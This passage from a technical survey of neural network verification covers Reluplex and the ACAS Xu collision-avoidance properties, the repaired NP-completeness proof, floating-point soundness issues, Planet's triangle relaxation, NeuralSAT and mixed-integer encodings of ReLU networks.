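and the lower bound follows in the same way. If the lower bound of z turns out to be positive, the ReLU must be active. If the upper bound is negative, it must be inactive. In either case the solver never needs to split on it.

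This is interval arithmetic, but pivoting can produce rows that link variables the original equations did not link directly. The example ends with the row z₂ = −z₁ + s₁ + s₂, which connects the two ReLUs without involving x. This row helps with the earlier, harder query of whether y can reach 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. An SMT solver that chooses both phases independently has four cases to consider, but with the new row a single split is enough. If z₁ ≥ 0, the row gives z₂ ≤ 0, so h₂ = 0 and y is at most 1. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y is again at most 1.

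Katz and colleagues saw the same effect on the aircraft networks. After they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new bounds often fixed all the others as active or inactive. Tightening takes time, so the program updated one variable's bounds after each pivot and worked through the whole tableau only once every few thousand pivots.

When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the solver has reached a contradiction and must undo a split. Conflict analysis identifies which split was responsible. For example, if the solver has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that already followed from the fifth, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once, without trying their other cases.

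Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut for cases where the lower bound of z is only slightly below 0. The solver can raise the bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds also solves the original query. However, an UNSAT answer no longer proves that the original query has no solution, because the solver has excluded the values of z between the old bound and 0.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

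ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large commercial aircraft must carry. It chooses its advice by solving a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. The lookup table of advice for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, took up more than 2 GB, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. Neural networks trained to replace the table need less than 3 MB.

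Zakrzewski had already studied replacing a table with a neural network for fuel gauges in 2001. He bounded the difference between the network and the table over the whole input range, whereas Katz and colleagues checked whether the network's advice followed selected rules.

The system has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers trained a separate network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each of these 45 networks takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

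Each network scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The others are weak turns of 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns of 3 degrees per second, to the left or right. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points.

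### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules and looked for inputs that violate them. Each time below is the total for all the networks in its row.

| Rule | Networks and result | Time (hours) | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 for the 41 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proved | 0.1 | 88,388 |
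| | 35 violated | 22.9 | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
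| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Of the 171 combinations of a rule and a network, Reluplex proved 130, found a violation in 36 and timed out on five. The finished runs took about ten days of computing in total. The number of splits was tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases, which is good evidence that the solver could avoid splitting on most ReLUs. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the rule. Running times varied greatly. Rule 6 took more than two days on one network, while rule 4 averaged five minutes per network. Rule 7,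 which timed out, covers every distance, direction and speed in the system's range.

Rule 8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right, on almost the same heading, with 100 seconds left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Reluplex found an input that violated this rule, a real fault in which the network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

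They judged the 35 violations of rule 2 to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and the rule applied only to networks whose previous advisory was a turn. This explains why "clear of conflict" might not have the best score. It explains less well why, as Reluplex found, "clear of conflict" can have the worst of the five scores even when the intruder is more than ten miles away and much slower.

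These violations also show that the paper's introduction is too broad when it lists, as a proved property, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. Reluplex proved rules of this kind (6 and 10) on only one network each, and 35 of the networks can give "clear of conflict" the worst score for a distant intruder.

The exact input ranges also matter. In rule 3, "straight ahead" means within 3.4 degrees of the aircraft's course and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. Both aircraft fly at nearly 1,000 feet per second or faster, so they would meet in less than a second. Calling this "clear of conflict" would be badly wrong, but even a correct advisory would come too late to help. The proof therefore rules out that error but does not show that the network warns early enough.

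None of the rules covers a sequence of advisories. Showing that the aircraft avoid each other would require a model of their movement, as in the cart-pole study of 2015. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an existing formal analysis of the table-based controller, which had identified regions where no collision can occur.

### Robustness at five points

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks. They chose five arbitrary inputs and checked whether changing each input value by at most δ could alter the advisory. The table gives the result and the time in seconds, where "robust" means UNSAT and "changes" means SAT.

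| Point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | changes, 135 | changes, 239 | changes, 24 | robust, 609 | robust, 57 |
| 2 | robust, 5,880 | robust, 1,167 | robust, 285 | robust, 57 | robust, 5 |
| 3 | robust, 863 | robust, 436 | robust, 99 | robust, 53 | robust, 1 |
| 4 | changes, 2 | changes, 977 | changes, 1,168 | robust, 656 | robust, 7 |
| 5 | robust, 14,560 | robust, 4,344 | robust, 1,331 | robust, 221 | robust, 6 |

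Points 1 and 4 are robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05, so the nearest input with a different advisory lies between those distances. Testing values in between would narrow this range as far as the user likes. Bastani and colleagues' linear program could give only an upper limit on this distance, because it searched only one linear region.

Proofs took longer as the box grew, because more ReLUs can change phase in a larger box. At point 5, the time rose from six seconds to about four hours. The time to find a counterexample did not consistently rise with box size. At point 4, the solver needed two seconds for the largest box and almost 20 minutes for a box half as wide, although every counterexample in the smaller box also lies in the larger one. How soon the search happens to reach a solution seems to matter more than the size of the box.

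The aircraft networks have only five inputs, so these results give little evidence about images with hundreds of pixels. Katz and colleagues also defined global robustness, which resembles the global sensitivity that Pulina and Tacchella had studied. Checking either property requires two copies of the network, and Reluplex could prove global robustness only for small networks. Later that year, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) returned to robustness in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a paper for a workshop on verifying autonomous vehicles.

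### Repairing the NP-completeness proof

The paper's appendix contains the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One part of the proof must show that the problem is in NP, meaning that every satisfiable query has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. The other must show that it is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a flaw in each part, though they did not doubt the result.

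The hardness proof translates Boolean puzzles into ReLU networks, as described earlier. The puzzles are instances of 3-SAT, in which every clause has three members, each a variable or its negation. For each clause, the network computes a value c, which is 1 if the members add up to at least 1. The query is whether these values can add up to the number of clauses.

To keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues computed

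ReLU(ε − p) + ReLU(p − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and required the result to be between 0 and ε. But every p from 0 to 1 passes this test. At p = 0.5, for example, both ReLUs output 0.

The translation fails for a formula with the clauses "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p", which cannot both be true. At p = 0.5, the three members of each clause add up to 1.5, so c = 1 for both clauses and the total is 2. The query is therefore satisfiable although the formula is not.

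Sälzer and Lange replaced the condition with the absolute-value test described earlier. It requires the distance between p and ½ to equal ½, which excludes the false solution at p = ½.

The flaw in the other part concerns the certificate. Katz and colleagues used the violating input, since running the network on it confirms the violation. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that these numbers can be written down in a reasonable amount of space. Sälzer and Lange instead used the phases of the ReLUs, which take one bit per neuron. Once the phases are fixed, the query becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The same argument shows that the original certificate also works, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution always has one whose fractions are reasonably short.

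According to Sälzer and Lange, the journal version of the Reluplex paper, first published online in 2021, repairs the hardness proof in a slightly different way but still has the gap about input size.

The new proof also shows where the difficulty comes from. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, a solver can try every combination of phases and finish in polynomial time. Making the network shallow does not help. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange built a network with one hidden layer, 2n + m ReLUs and a single output:

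y = Σ |pᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's members)

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses, and each absolute value takes two ReLUs. With every pᵢ between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every pᵢ is 0 or 1. The second sum then lowers y if any clause is false. So y can equal n/2 if and only if the formula has a solution.

The problem also stays NP-hard when weights and biases can take only three values, which are 0, one chosen positive number and one chosen negative number. These constructions need at least one network input for each variable in the formula, so the aircraft networks, with five inputs each, do not resemble the networks in the proof. Sälzer and Lange left open whether limiting other features, such as the number of inputs, would make the problem easier.

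### Rounding errors

The proof that Reluplex is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that produced the results used floating-point numbers for speed. To limit rounding errors, Katz and colleagues had the program avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, the program also calculated the basic variables by putting the values of the non-basic variables into the original equations. It then added up the differences from the stored values. If the total exceeded 0.000001, it rebuilt the tableau from the original equations, using a short series of pivots. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

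Katz and colleagues state that these measures increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. For example, suppose z = 0.3 − x₁ − x₂, where x₁ must be at least 0.1, x₂ at least 0.2 and z at least 0. The only solution is x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.2, which gives z = 0. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, and it evaluates 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 as roughly −3 × 10⁻¹⁷. A solver that used this value as the upper bound of z would find it below the lower bound of 0 and wrongly answer UNSAT.

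Solvers usually prevent a false UNSAT by tolerating small violations, but the tolerance can produce a false SAT instead. The check after every 5,000 pivots does not remove the risk of a false UNSAT either, because it measures errors in the current values, while an UNSAT answer depends on derived bounds. Rebuilding the tableau does not by itself correct a bound already derived from inaccurate coefficients.

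The risk of error is therefore greater for the proofs than for the violations. Anyone can confirm the violations of rules 2 and 8 by running the networks, but the 130 proofs of the rules and the 19 proofs of robustness rest on arithmetic that nobody can check from the answers alone. The table of robustness results at least contains no contradictions, such as a point reported as robust at 0.1 but with a counterexample at 0.05. This is a weak test, since most of the 25 answers could be wrong without producing a contradiction.

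Wrong answers do occur in practice. Bunel and colleagues got false counterexamples from Gurobi, which they could detect by running the network on them. A false UNSAT is harder to notice because it comes with no counterexample to check. Researchers who judge a verifier by the errors they notice may therefore overestimate how reliable its proofs are.

Katz and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to repeat the final steps of a solution in exact arithmetic, and the other is to produce a proof that a separate program can check. A checkable proof seems the stronger remedy for UNSAT answers, because users then have to trust only the checker, not the whole solver. Researchers later added proof production to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The abstraction method of 2025 combines Marabou's proofs with its own.

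### Marabou and Conv-Reluplex

Reluplex was a proof-of-concept program built by modifying GLPK, an open-source linear-programming package. By 2020, when Elboher and colleagues combined Marabou with abstraction, Marabou had replaced Reluplex as a basis for new methods. DeepCDCL added clause learning to Marabou in 2024.

Reluplex is still in use. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to convolutional networks, which extract features from an image and then classify those features with fully connected layers. The method takes the features extracted from an image and lets each one vary by up to δ. Reluplex then checks only the fully connected layers. If it finds features that change the label, two further algorithms try to work backwards to an image that produces them.

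In a test on one MNIST image of a 6, Reluplex proved that the label could not change if each feature moved by at most δ = 0.2. At 0.3 it found feature values that the network classified as a 5, and at 0.5 it also found values classified as an 8. A small change to the image's pixels might move a feature by more than 0.2, which the proof for 0.2 does not cover. DLV was meant to address this problem by requiring the region in each layer to cover the one before it, but Conv-Reluplex sets the range of the features directly.

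A counterexample consists of altered features, and there may be no image that produces them. To look for one, the method first reverses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. For example, if a window contains 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the altered feature is 4, the method lowers the 5 and the 6 to 4. It then solves linear constraints to find pixels between 0 and 1 that produce the values in the windows, and discards the counterexample if there are none.

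As printed, the rule for reversing max-pooling can only lower values. If the altered feature were 7, the window would stay at 1, 1, 5 and 6, and its largest value would still be 6. The reconstructed image would then lack the features that Reluplex found, so it has to be run through the network again to confirm that its label changes. Discarding a counterexample can also be premature, because different values in the window might have led to a valid image.

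Xu and colleagues generated 200 adversarial images for each of the digits 1, 3 and 6 and used half of them to retrain the network. The original network misclassified all the adversarial images. After retraining, it classified 99.65% of them correctly, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 94.98% to 94.89%. But the same method had generated both the training and test images from the original network. As Bastani and colleagues had warned ten years earlier, a network can become robust to one algorithm's adversarial examples and remain vulnerable to those of others.

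## Planet and the linear relaxation of a whole network (2017)

Reluplex puts only loose limits on a ReLU until the neuron's phase is fixed. Rüdiger Ehlers, at the University of Bremen, worked on these limits first. Before the search begins, his verifier, Planet, builds a single linear program that over-approximates the behaviour of the whole network. It then uses that program to reject wrong phases early.

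### A triangle around each ReLU

Suppose a ReLU has input z and output a, and z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. On a graph, the neuron's behaviour is a bent line that runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The output is never below 0 and never below z, which gives two constraints. The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which rises by u over a distance of u − l. The ReLU never goes above this line because its graph only bends upwards. Together, the constraints are:

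a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The three constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). If z lies between −1 and 1, for instance, the third constraint is a ≤ (z + 1)/2, so at z = 0 the relaxed neuron may output anything from 0 to 0.5, while the real neuron outputs 0.

The triangle is the tightest enclosure of the neuron that linear constraints on z and a can give. Its three corners all lie on the graph of the ReLU, and any linear constraints that admit the corners also admit the rest of the triangle. The triangle can only shrink if l and u move closer together. Its area is −lu/2, so halving both bounds reduces the area to a quarter.

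A mixed-integer solver can also arrive at this triangle. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a big-M encoding with the same l and u has exactly this triangle as its relaxation.

Planet also handles MaxPool neurons, which output the largest of their inputs. If the inputs d₁, ..., dₖ have lower bounds l₁, ..., lₖ, the constraints on the output c are:

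c ≥ dᵢ for every i

c ≤ Σᵢ (dᵢ − lᵢ) + maxᵢ lᵢ

The second constraint holds because the largest input, dⱼ, equals (dⱼ − lⱼ) + lⱼ. Here dⱼ − lⱼ is one of the terms in the sum, none of which is negative, and lⱼ is at most the largest lower bound. Ehlers describes these constraints as the tightest possible, but that is true only if the inputs have no upper bounds. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the constraints allow c = 2 when both inputs are 1.

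### Tightening the bounds with linear programs

The triangles require bounds for every neuron. Planet first computes these bounds with interval arithmetic, then builds a linear program from the input limits, the equations of all the layers, the triangles and the condition on the outputs. It minimises and maximises each neuron's value under these constraints. Any tighter bound makes a triangle smaller, which may tighten other bounds, so Planet repeats the process until the bounds hardly change.

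A small example shows what the linear program adds to interval arithmetic. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let a third ReLU receive the sum of two others minus a constant:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), z = a + b − 1.2

Interval arithmetic lets a and b both reach 1, which gives z an upper bound of 0.8 and leaves the phase of the third ReLU undecided. The triangles limit a + b to 1, so z is at most −0.2, the third ReLU is always inactive, and Planet never has to split on it. The big-M constraints with M = 1 gave the same limit on a + b for these two ReLUs. Thrun's validity interval analysis, which treated one layer at a time, would have lost this limit.

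Repeating the bound computation helps most when the condition on the outputs restricts earlier neurons. Take a single ReLU with input x between −1 and 1 and output a, where the query requires a to be at least 0.6 and at least 0.2 greater than x. The first linear program has solutions, such as x = 0.2 and a = 0.6, but minimising and maximising x shows that it must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. Since x is now always positive, the ReLU is active and a = x, so a cannot exceed x by 0.2. The linear program in the second round is therefore infeasible, which proves the query UNSAT without any search.

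*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* credits recent studies with showing that output constraints can tighten neuron bounds. Planet already used them this way in 2017.

The drawback is that each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron, each covering the entire network. A network with 300 ReLUs therefore needs at least 600 linear programs per round.

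### Choosing phases with a SAT solver

If the bounds do not settle the query, Planet starts a search controlled by MiniSat, an open-source solver for Boolean formulas. MiniSat chooses a phase for one neuron at a time. A ReLU has two phases, and a MaxPool neuron has one for each input that could be the largest.

After MiniSat chooses a ReLU's phase, Planet first updates the neurons' intervals by simple arithmetic, without a linear program. Suppose two ReLUs with separate inputs have outputs a and b between 0 and 1, and a later ReLU receives a + b − 1.2, so it could be active or inactive. If MiniSat makes the first ReLU inactive, a becomes 0 and the later ReLU's input is at most −0.2, so it must be inactive too. Ehlers compares this to unit propagation in SAT solving, where a solver sets a variable because only one value is still possible.

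Planet then tests the partial choice with a linear program, which uses exact equations for neurons with a chosen phase and triangles for the others. If the program has no solution, no choice of phases for the remaining neurons can give it one, so Planet can skip all those choices. If the program has a solution once MiniSat has chosen every phase, that solution is a counterexample.

When a partial choice of phases fails, Planet looks for a small subset that explains the failure. It uses elastic filtering, a linear programming technique that John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks published in 1991. Each constraint from a chosen phase gets a slack variable, which measures how far a solution violates that constraint. The solver then minimises the total slack.

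Suppose MiniSat has chosen three phases, which require x ≥ 0.3, x ≤ −0.1 and x ≤ 0.9. The first two contradict each other, and the third is irrelevant. With slack, the constraints are:

x ≥ 0.3 − s₁, x ≤ −0.1 + s₂, x ≤ 0.9 + s₃

The smallest possible total is 0.4, which the solver may reach with x = −0.1 and s₁ = 0.4, breaking only the first constraint. Planet makes that constraint strict by fixing s₁ at 0 and solves again. Now x must be at least 0.3, which breaks the second constraint and makes s₂ = 0.4. Once Planet makes this constraint strict too, the program has no solution. The first two phases are therefore enough to cause the contradiction, and MiniSat learns a clause that forbids this pair. The clause omits the third phase, so it also applies to branches where the third neuron is in its other phase.

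Keeping clauses short in this way costs several linear programs per clause, usually about one for each phase it contains.

The search must end because there are finitely many phase combinations and every clause excludes at least one. In exact arithmetic, Planet is sound and complete for networks of linear, ReLU and MaxPool layers.

### The vehicle-collision queries

Ehlers first tested Planet on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs describe the vehicles' relative position, the second vehicle's speed and direction, and how quickly each vehicle turns. The network has a layer of 40 linear neurons, MaxPool neurons that each take the largest of four values, and a layer of 19 ReLUs before the two outputs.

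The queries concerned local robustness. For each of 100 training examples, Ehlers used bisection to find how far the inputs could change before the predicted label changed. Bisection tests a distance, then a smaller or larger one depending on the answer, so the tested distances soon get close to the network's real limit. Each example took five steps, for a total of 500 queries.

Yices and Gurobi were too slow on these queries with the plain encoding but much faster with Planet's linear constraints added. Ehlers allowed one hour per query. With the added constraints, Gurobi was faster than Planet in most cases.

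Gurobi used Planet's relaxation here but none of its search methods (elastic filtering, MiniSat and specialised phase propagation). Most of the improvement over the plain encodings on these queries must therefore have come from the relaxation and the bounds it relies on, which a general-purpose solver could use well without any specialised search.

Planet's search may still have been useful despite this comparison, because Planet solved its linear programs with GLPK, the package Reluplex also used, whereas Gurobi has its own highly optimised solver. Running Planet's search with Gurobi in place of GLPK would have separated the quality of the search from the speed of the solver.

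### Noise on a handwritten 3

The second network was a reduced version of LeNet for MNIST digits. It has 784 inputs, a convolutional layer of 507 neurons, 48 MaxPool neurons with 16 inputs each, and ReLU layers of 8 and 10 neurons. Ehlers gives the total as 1,341 nodes, although these layers add up to 1,357. The number of phase combinations is 16⁴⁸ × 2¹⁸, or 2²¹⁰. (The paper prints 2¹⁶².)

Ehlers took an image that the network correctly labelled as a 3 and checked whether noise could make the network label it a 2. The three outermost rows and columns of pixels on each side stayed fixed. When every other pixel could change by up to 8% of the brightness range, Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that no such change would make the network label the image a 2. At 12%, Planet had not found an answer after four hours.

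He then replaced the limit on each pixel's change with a limit on the difference in noise between neighbouring pixels. This difference could be at most 5% of the brightness range, as it might be with a smudge on scanned paper. The new rule allows changes much larger than 12%, because noise that starts at zero at the fixed border and grows by 5% per pixel can reach 55% in the middle of the image. Planet proved in about nine minutes that no such noise could turn the 3 into a 2.

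The size of the allowed change is therefore a poor guide to how hard a query is. The smoothness rule consists of linear constraints between pixels, which Planet can add directly to its linear program. These constraints exclude patterns that brighten one pixel and darken the next, which adversarial examples often need. Most robustness studies use box constraints, which bound each input separately and so cannot express the smoothness rule.

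Both proofs concern one image and one wrong label, so each covers only one of the nine queries needed for full local robustness.

The network has more than a thousand nodes, but more than half are inputs, another 507 are linear, and only 66 have phases. An aircraft network with 300 ReLUs has more neurons with phases, but each of the 48 MaxPool neurons in this network has 16 possible phases, so the two networks are hard to compare by size alone.

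### How Planet differs from Reluplex

Reluplex and Planet both split on the phases of neurons and solve linear programs in between. The table shows the main differences.

| | Reluplex | Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on an undecided ReLU | a ≤ u | a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) |
| When it fixes a phase | when bounds force it, or after repeated repairs fail | when MiniSat chooses it, or when earlier choices force it |
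| When it can return a counterexample | as soon as all ReLU pairs agree | once every neuron has a phase |
| Layers | linear, ReLU | linear, ReLU, MaxPool |

Bunel and colleagues illustrate the first difference with a network that has two inputs between −2 and 2:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), y = −a − b

The rule is that y stays above −5. Each ReLU's input lies between −4 and 4. Reluplex's limits let a and b both be 4, so y could be as low as −8 and the solver has to search further. Planet's triangles give a + b ≤ 4, so y is at least −4 and the rule holds. (The paper gives this bound as −3, which cannot be right because y is −4 when both inputs are 2.)

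Reluplex has an advantage when a counterexample exists, because its repairs may reach one after few or no splits, while Planet has to settle the phase of every neuron first. According to Bunel and colleagues, Planet also has no rule for deciding which neurons to split on first. This may help explain why Planet solved none of the satisfiable ACAS Xu queries in their tests.

The difference in supported layers is less fundamental. Since max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p), a user can rewrite any MaxPool neuron with ReLUs. But a maximum of 16 values takes 15 ReLUs, so the 48 MaxPool neurons in the digit network would become 720 ReLUs.

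### A fixed safety margin

Like Reluplex, Planet calculates in floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs are not fully rigorous. To allow for rounding errors, it applies a fixed margin of 0.0001 whenever it compares two values. Ehlers considered this sufficient for the networks in his experiments. He also reported that Planet never disagreed with Yices, which calculates with exact fractions, on the queries he used to compare them.

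That agreement is useful evidence for the small collision network, but a fixed margin cannot be right for every network. An error of 0.000001 in one neuron grows to 0.001, ten times the margin, if the next layer multiplies it by 1,000. Urban and Miné accept tools that are sound only for real numbers, provided their developers say so clearly.

Rounding still causes errors in newer verifiers. Isac and colleagues report a query for which PICID answered UNSAT although Marabou had found a counterexample. PICID's proof had gaps at the steps that might have been wrong. Planet does not produce a proof that could be checked for such gaps.

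### The triangle in later verifiers

The triangle relaxation became a standard tool under several names. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) calls it the Planet relaxation and describes it as the tightest of the three linear relaxations compared in the paper. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) calls it the Δ-relaxation and notes that researchers have often used it with substantial success, both in linear programs and in faster methods that pass bounds from layer to layer.

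The "barrier" in that title is a limit on any method that relaxes each neuron separately. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) contains a proof that the best convex relaxation of a single neuron is the smallest convex region around its graph, which for a ReLU is the triangle. But several neurons together can still behave in ways that the real network cannot. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs:

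a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The sum a + b never exceeds 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, however, both ReLUs have the input 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5, so the relaxed sum can reach 3. Tighter bounds on the individual neurons cannot help, because each input does range from −2 to 2. A verifier has to split on a neuron or add a constraint that covers both neurons, such as a + b ≤ 2. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes such multi-neuron relaxations as a way to overcome the barrier.

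Another weakness of Planet is that it does not redraw its triangles during the search. When MiniSat fixes a phase, the set of allowed inputs shrinks, so many neurons could have tighter bounds. Bunel and colleagues built a variant that recalculates the bounds after every split, but this requires solving many more linear programs. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) still describes the field as lacking a way to tighten the bounds of intermediate layers with little computation, a gap its own method is meant to fill.

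By 2025, the usual approach was to relax the network and split only where the relaxation was too loose for a proof. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this the state of the art.

### NeuralSAT and the return of clause learning

Most of these branch-and-bound tools did not learn clauses from failed choices, but NeuralSAT combines clause learning with modern relaxations. Like Planet, it uses Boolean variables for the phases of neurons, tests partial choices with linear programs and a relaxation, and infers further phases from the resulting bounds. It also occasionally restarts the search with a different order of choices, keeping the learned clauses.

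*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced NeuralSAT, tests it with and without restarts on 60 hard queries about image classifiers. Restarts let NeuralSAT prove 20 more properties, an increase of 53%. Both versions learned clauses, so the test measures the benefit of restarting with those clauses, not of clause learning alone. The paper wrongly states that Planet gave up the benefits of clause learning, since Planet used elastic filtering to produce clauses for MiniSat.

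*NeuralSAT* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) describes a later version of the tool that searches in parallel and calculates most bounds on graphics processors. NeuralSAT came second in the 2024 verification competition, with 1,113 points to 1,200 for α,β-CROWN and 751 for Marabou. In a new run on the competition's queries, the improved version proved 1,296 properties and found 981 violations. α,β-CROWN proved 1,298 and found 982, but its developers had tuned its settings for each set of queries, while NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout.

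PICID derives its clauses from proofs, so it avoids the series of linear programs that Planet needs for each clause. Isac and colleagues ran PICID on 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 90 minutes each. Without parallel search, PICID proved 95 properties, compared with 82 for a version of Marabou that produces proofs in the same format. NeuralSAT proved 135. Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's lead to fast approximate methods that PICID leaves out because it is hard to produce detailed proofs for them. As in the collision study of 2017, good relaxations seem to have mattered more than a sophisticated search.

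Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that clauses can also save work across several queries. If a combination of phases is impossible for every input in a large box, it is also impossible in any smaller box inside it, provided the network is the same and the output condition is no looser. The bisection that produced Ehlers's collision queries creates many pairs of nested boxes like this. When a distance is too large, every later test for that example uses a smaller box, so the clauses from the failed test remain valid. Clauses do not carry over from a smaller box to a larger one. Elsaleh and colleagues added this reuse to Marabou and made it up to 1.9 times faster on series of related queries.

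## Mixed-integer programs for ReLU networks (2017)

When Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to the input of Gurobi, a general-purpose solver, Gurobi became faster than Planet on most of his collision queries. Five other groups also used a commercial solver in 2017, either Gurobi or IBM's CPLEX, and improved its input by changing the constants in the constraints, the number of 0-1 variables or the way they posed the question.

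### Reachability with one large constant

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used the simplest encoding of the five. It has one 0-1 variable for each ReLU and the same "sufficiently large" constant M for all of them. They framed the usual verification query as reachability, asking whether any input in one set can produce an output in another, where linear constraints describe both sets.

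To allow for rounding errors, Lomuscio and Maganti added a small slack term to the constraints of each ReLU and had Gurobi minimise the total slack. They accepted a solution only if the total was at most 0.000001, or 0.0001 for problems with binary inputs. The slack makes a false UNSAT less likely but, like Planet's fixed margin, does not rule it out. It can also let through a false counterexample.

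The main case was a cart-pole controller with three layers of 16 ReLUs. The network scores two actions, pushing right and pushing left. One rule required pushing right to score at least 10 points more than pushing left when the cart is near the left end of its track. Gurobi proved this for a narrow range of states in which the pole leans to the right. For a wider range, it found a violation in less than a second. The cart was near the left end and moving left, the pole leaned slightly to the right, and the controller pushed left. Unlike the 2015 cart-pole study, these queries covered single decisions and did not model the physics.

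Lomuscio and Maganti reported results for 18 queries, 14 of which took less than a second. The slowest took 47 seconds, on a controller with 232 ReLUs. They wrote that they could handle more than 500 ReLUs with ease, whereas Katz and colleagues had shown results for only 300. But the network with more than 500 ReLUs was a news classifier with a single hidden layer. Lomuscio and Maganti fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs and searched for an input that they knew existed, which is much easier than proving a property of a six-layer network.

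They also stressed that they used one switch per ReLU instead of the equivalent pair in Katz and colleagues' encoding, but this is unlikely to explain much. It may matter more that the programs had only 31 to 42 binary variables, although the cart-pole network has 48 hidden ReLUs. Either the translation or Gurobi's preprocessing had apparently fixed some of the phases in advance, which the other groups did deliberately.

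### Smaller constants and tighter bounds

In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) used interval arithmetic to calculate a separate M for each ReLU. If the interval showed that a ReLU was always active or always inactive, they left out its switch.

For harder queries they instead calculated each neuron's bounds with a small mixed-integer program covering the two layers before it, and these programs are independent, so they can run in parallel. They also told CPLEX to split first on the ReLUs in the early layers, because those influence all the later ones.

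They compared the three encodings on 20 local robustness queries about MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per query:

| Encoding | Solved, 2 layers of 50 ReLUs | Solved, 4 layers of 50 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| M = 10,000 everywhere | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| M from interval arithmetic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Bounds from small programs, early layers first | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Interval arithmetic alone therefore helped very little and made several queries slower. Most of the improvement came from the small programs, although they added overhead to easy queries, some of which went from 0.3 seconds to more than 16.

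The paper's title refers to a more ambitious measure that covers all inputs at once. For a label m, the maximum resilience Φₘ is the smallest total change that can make at least k other labels score as high as m, starting from any input that the network confidently labels m. "Confidently" means that the network gives m at least α times the probability of every other label. Without k and α, Φₘ could be zero, because an input exactly on the border between two labels needs no change. Cheng and colleagues used k = 2.

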